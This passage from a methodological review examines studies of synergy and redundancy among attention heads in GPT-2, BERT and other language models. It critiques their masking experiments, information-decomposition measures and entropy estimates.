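The most informative experiment concerns a small language model, GPT-2, and a task called indirect object identification. After "Ann and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", for example, the model should predict "Ann". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and their roles. Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads and tested all 1,024 coalitions, replacing the output of each absent head with its average. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name to the other one. These are four of the ten heads, labelled by layer and position:

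| Head | Role | Gain alone | $U$ | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | steers away from the repeated name | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 9.6 | copies the correct name | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | copies the correct name | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 4.11 | attends to the previous word | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Head 4.11 does almost nothing alone (with the other nine heads replaced) but helps in some contexts. Head 9.6 helps slightly alone but does considerable harm in its worst context. A single average would hide both patterns. However, removing one head from the intact model is also a standard test, and it might reveal some of these heads without a search for extremes.

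Aghilar and colleagues expected heads with the same role to be mostly redundant, and state that the results confirm this. But in their averages for the ten heads, synergy is higher than redundancy, at 0.27 versus 0.17 for pairs of name-copying heads and 0.20 versus 0.04 for pairs of heads that steer away from the repeated name. In a larger analysis of 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher in both groups.

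The choice of heads also changes the individual scores. Expanding the set from ten heads to 26 lowers the standalone gain of head 8.6 from 0.47 to 0.02 and raises its synergy from 1.35 to 2.57. The standalone gain is now measured without the 25 other heads, so some of the support that the first analysis left in place counts as synergy in the second.

### Synergy from recorded activity

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy in the recorded activity of attention heads instead of masking them. They recorded the strength of each head's output while language models generated 100 words or word pieces, then estimated how much information each pair of heads carried about later activity, separately and together. In several model families, the middle layers were relatively synergistic and the early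 and late layers relatively redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training. Disrupting the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than disrupting random or redundant heads did.

That result shows that the heads matter, but not that they matter jointly. A test of interaction would compare the damage from disabling two heads together with the damage from disabling each separately. The measure may also overstate synergy. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule, which counts all the information in the weaker source as redundant. Van Santen and colleagues prove that, for two sources and a target, this rule gives the largest synergy of any decomposition without negative parts. In their simulations, it gave positive synergy in 86% of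 models whose log-odds were purely additive. Comparisons between layers may still be valid despite this bias, but a positive score is weak evidence of synergy.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) has problems with both signs and sample size. It applies the Möbius transform to entropy, a measure of how varied the heads' outputs are. All the reported coefficients for triples are negative, and Bouchaffra concludes that the heads are redundant. But for three identical heads, the stated formula gives negative pair coefficients and a positive triple coefficient, as in the rule where any of three features is enough. The reported signs are the reverse of what the formula gives, so under the stated formula the same data would have given positive triple coefficients and looked like synergy.

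The entropies themselves are also doubtful. Bouchaffra used 500 samples, which can show an entropy of at most $\ln 500 \approx 6.215$. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has a score of 6.215. A pair gets this score when almost every sample produces a different output from each head, even if the heads are completely independent, because each head and every group of heads then has the maximum entropy.
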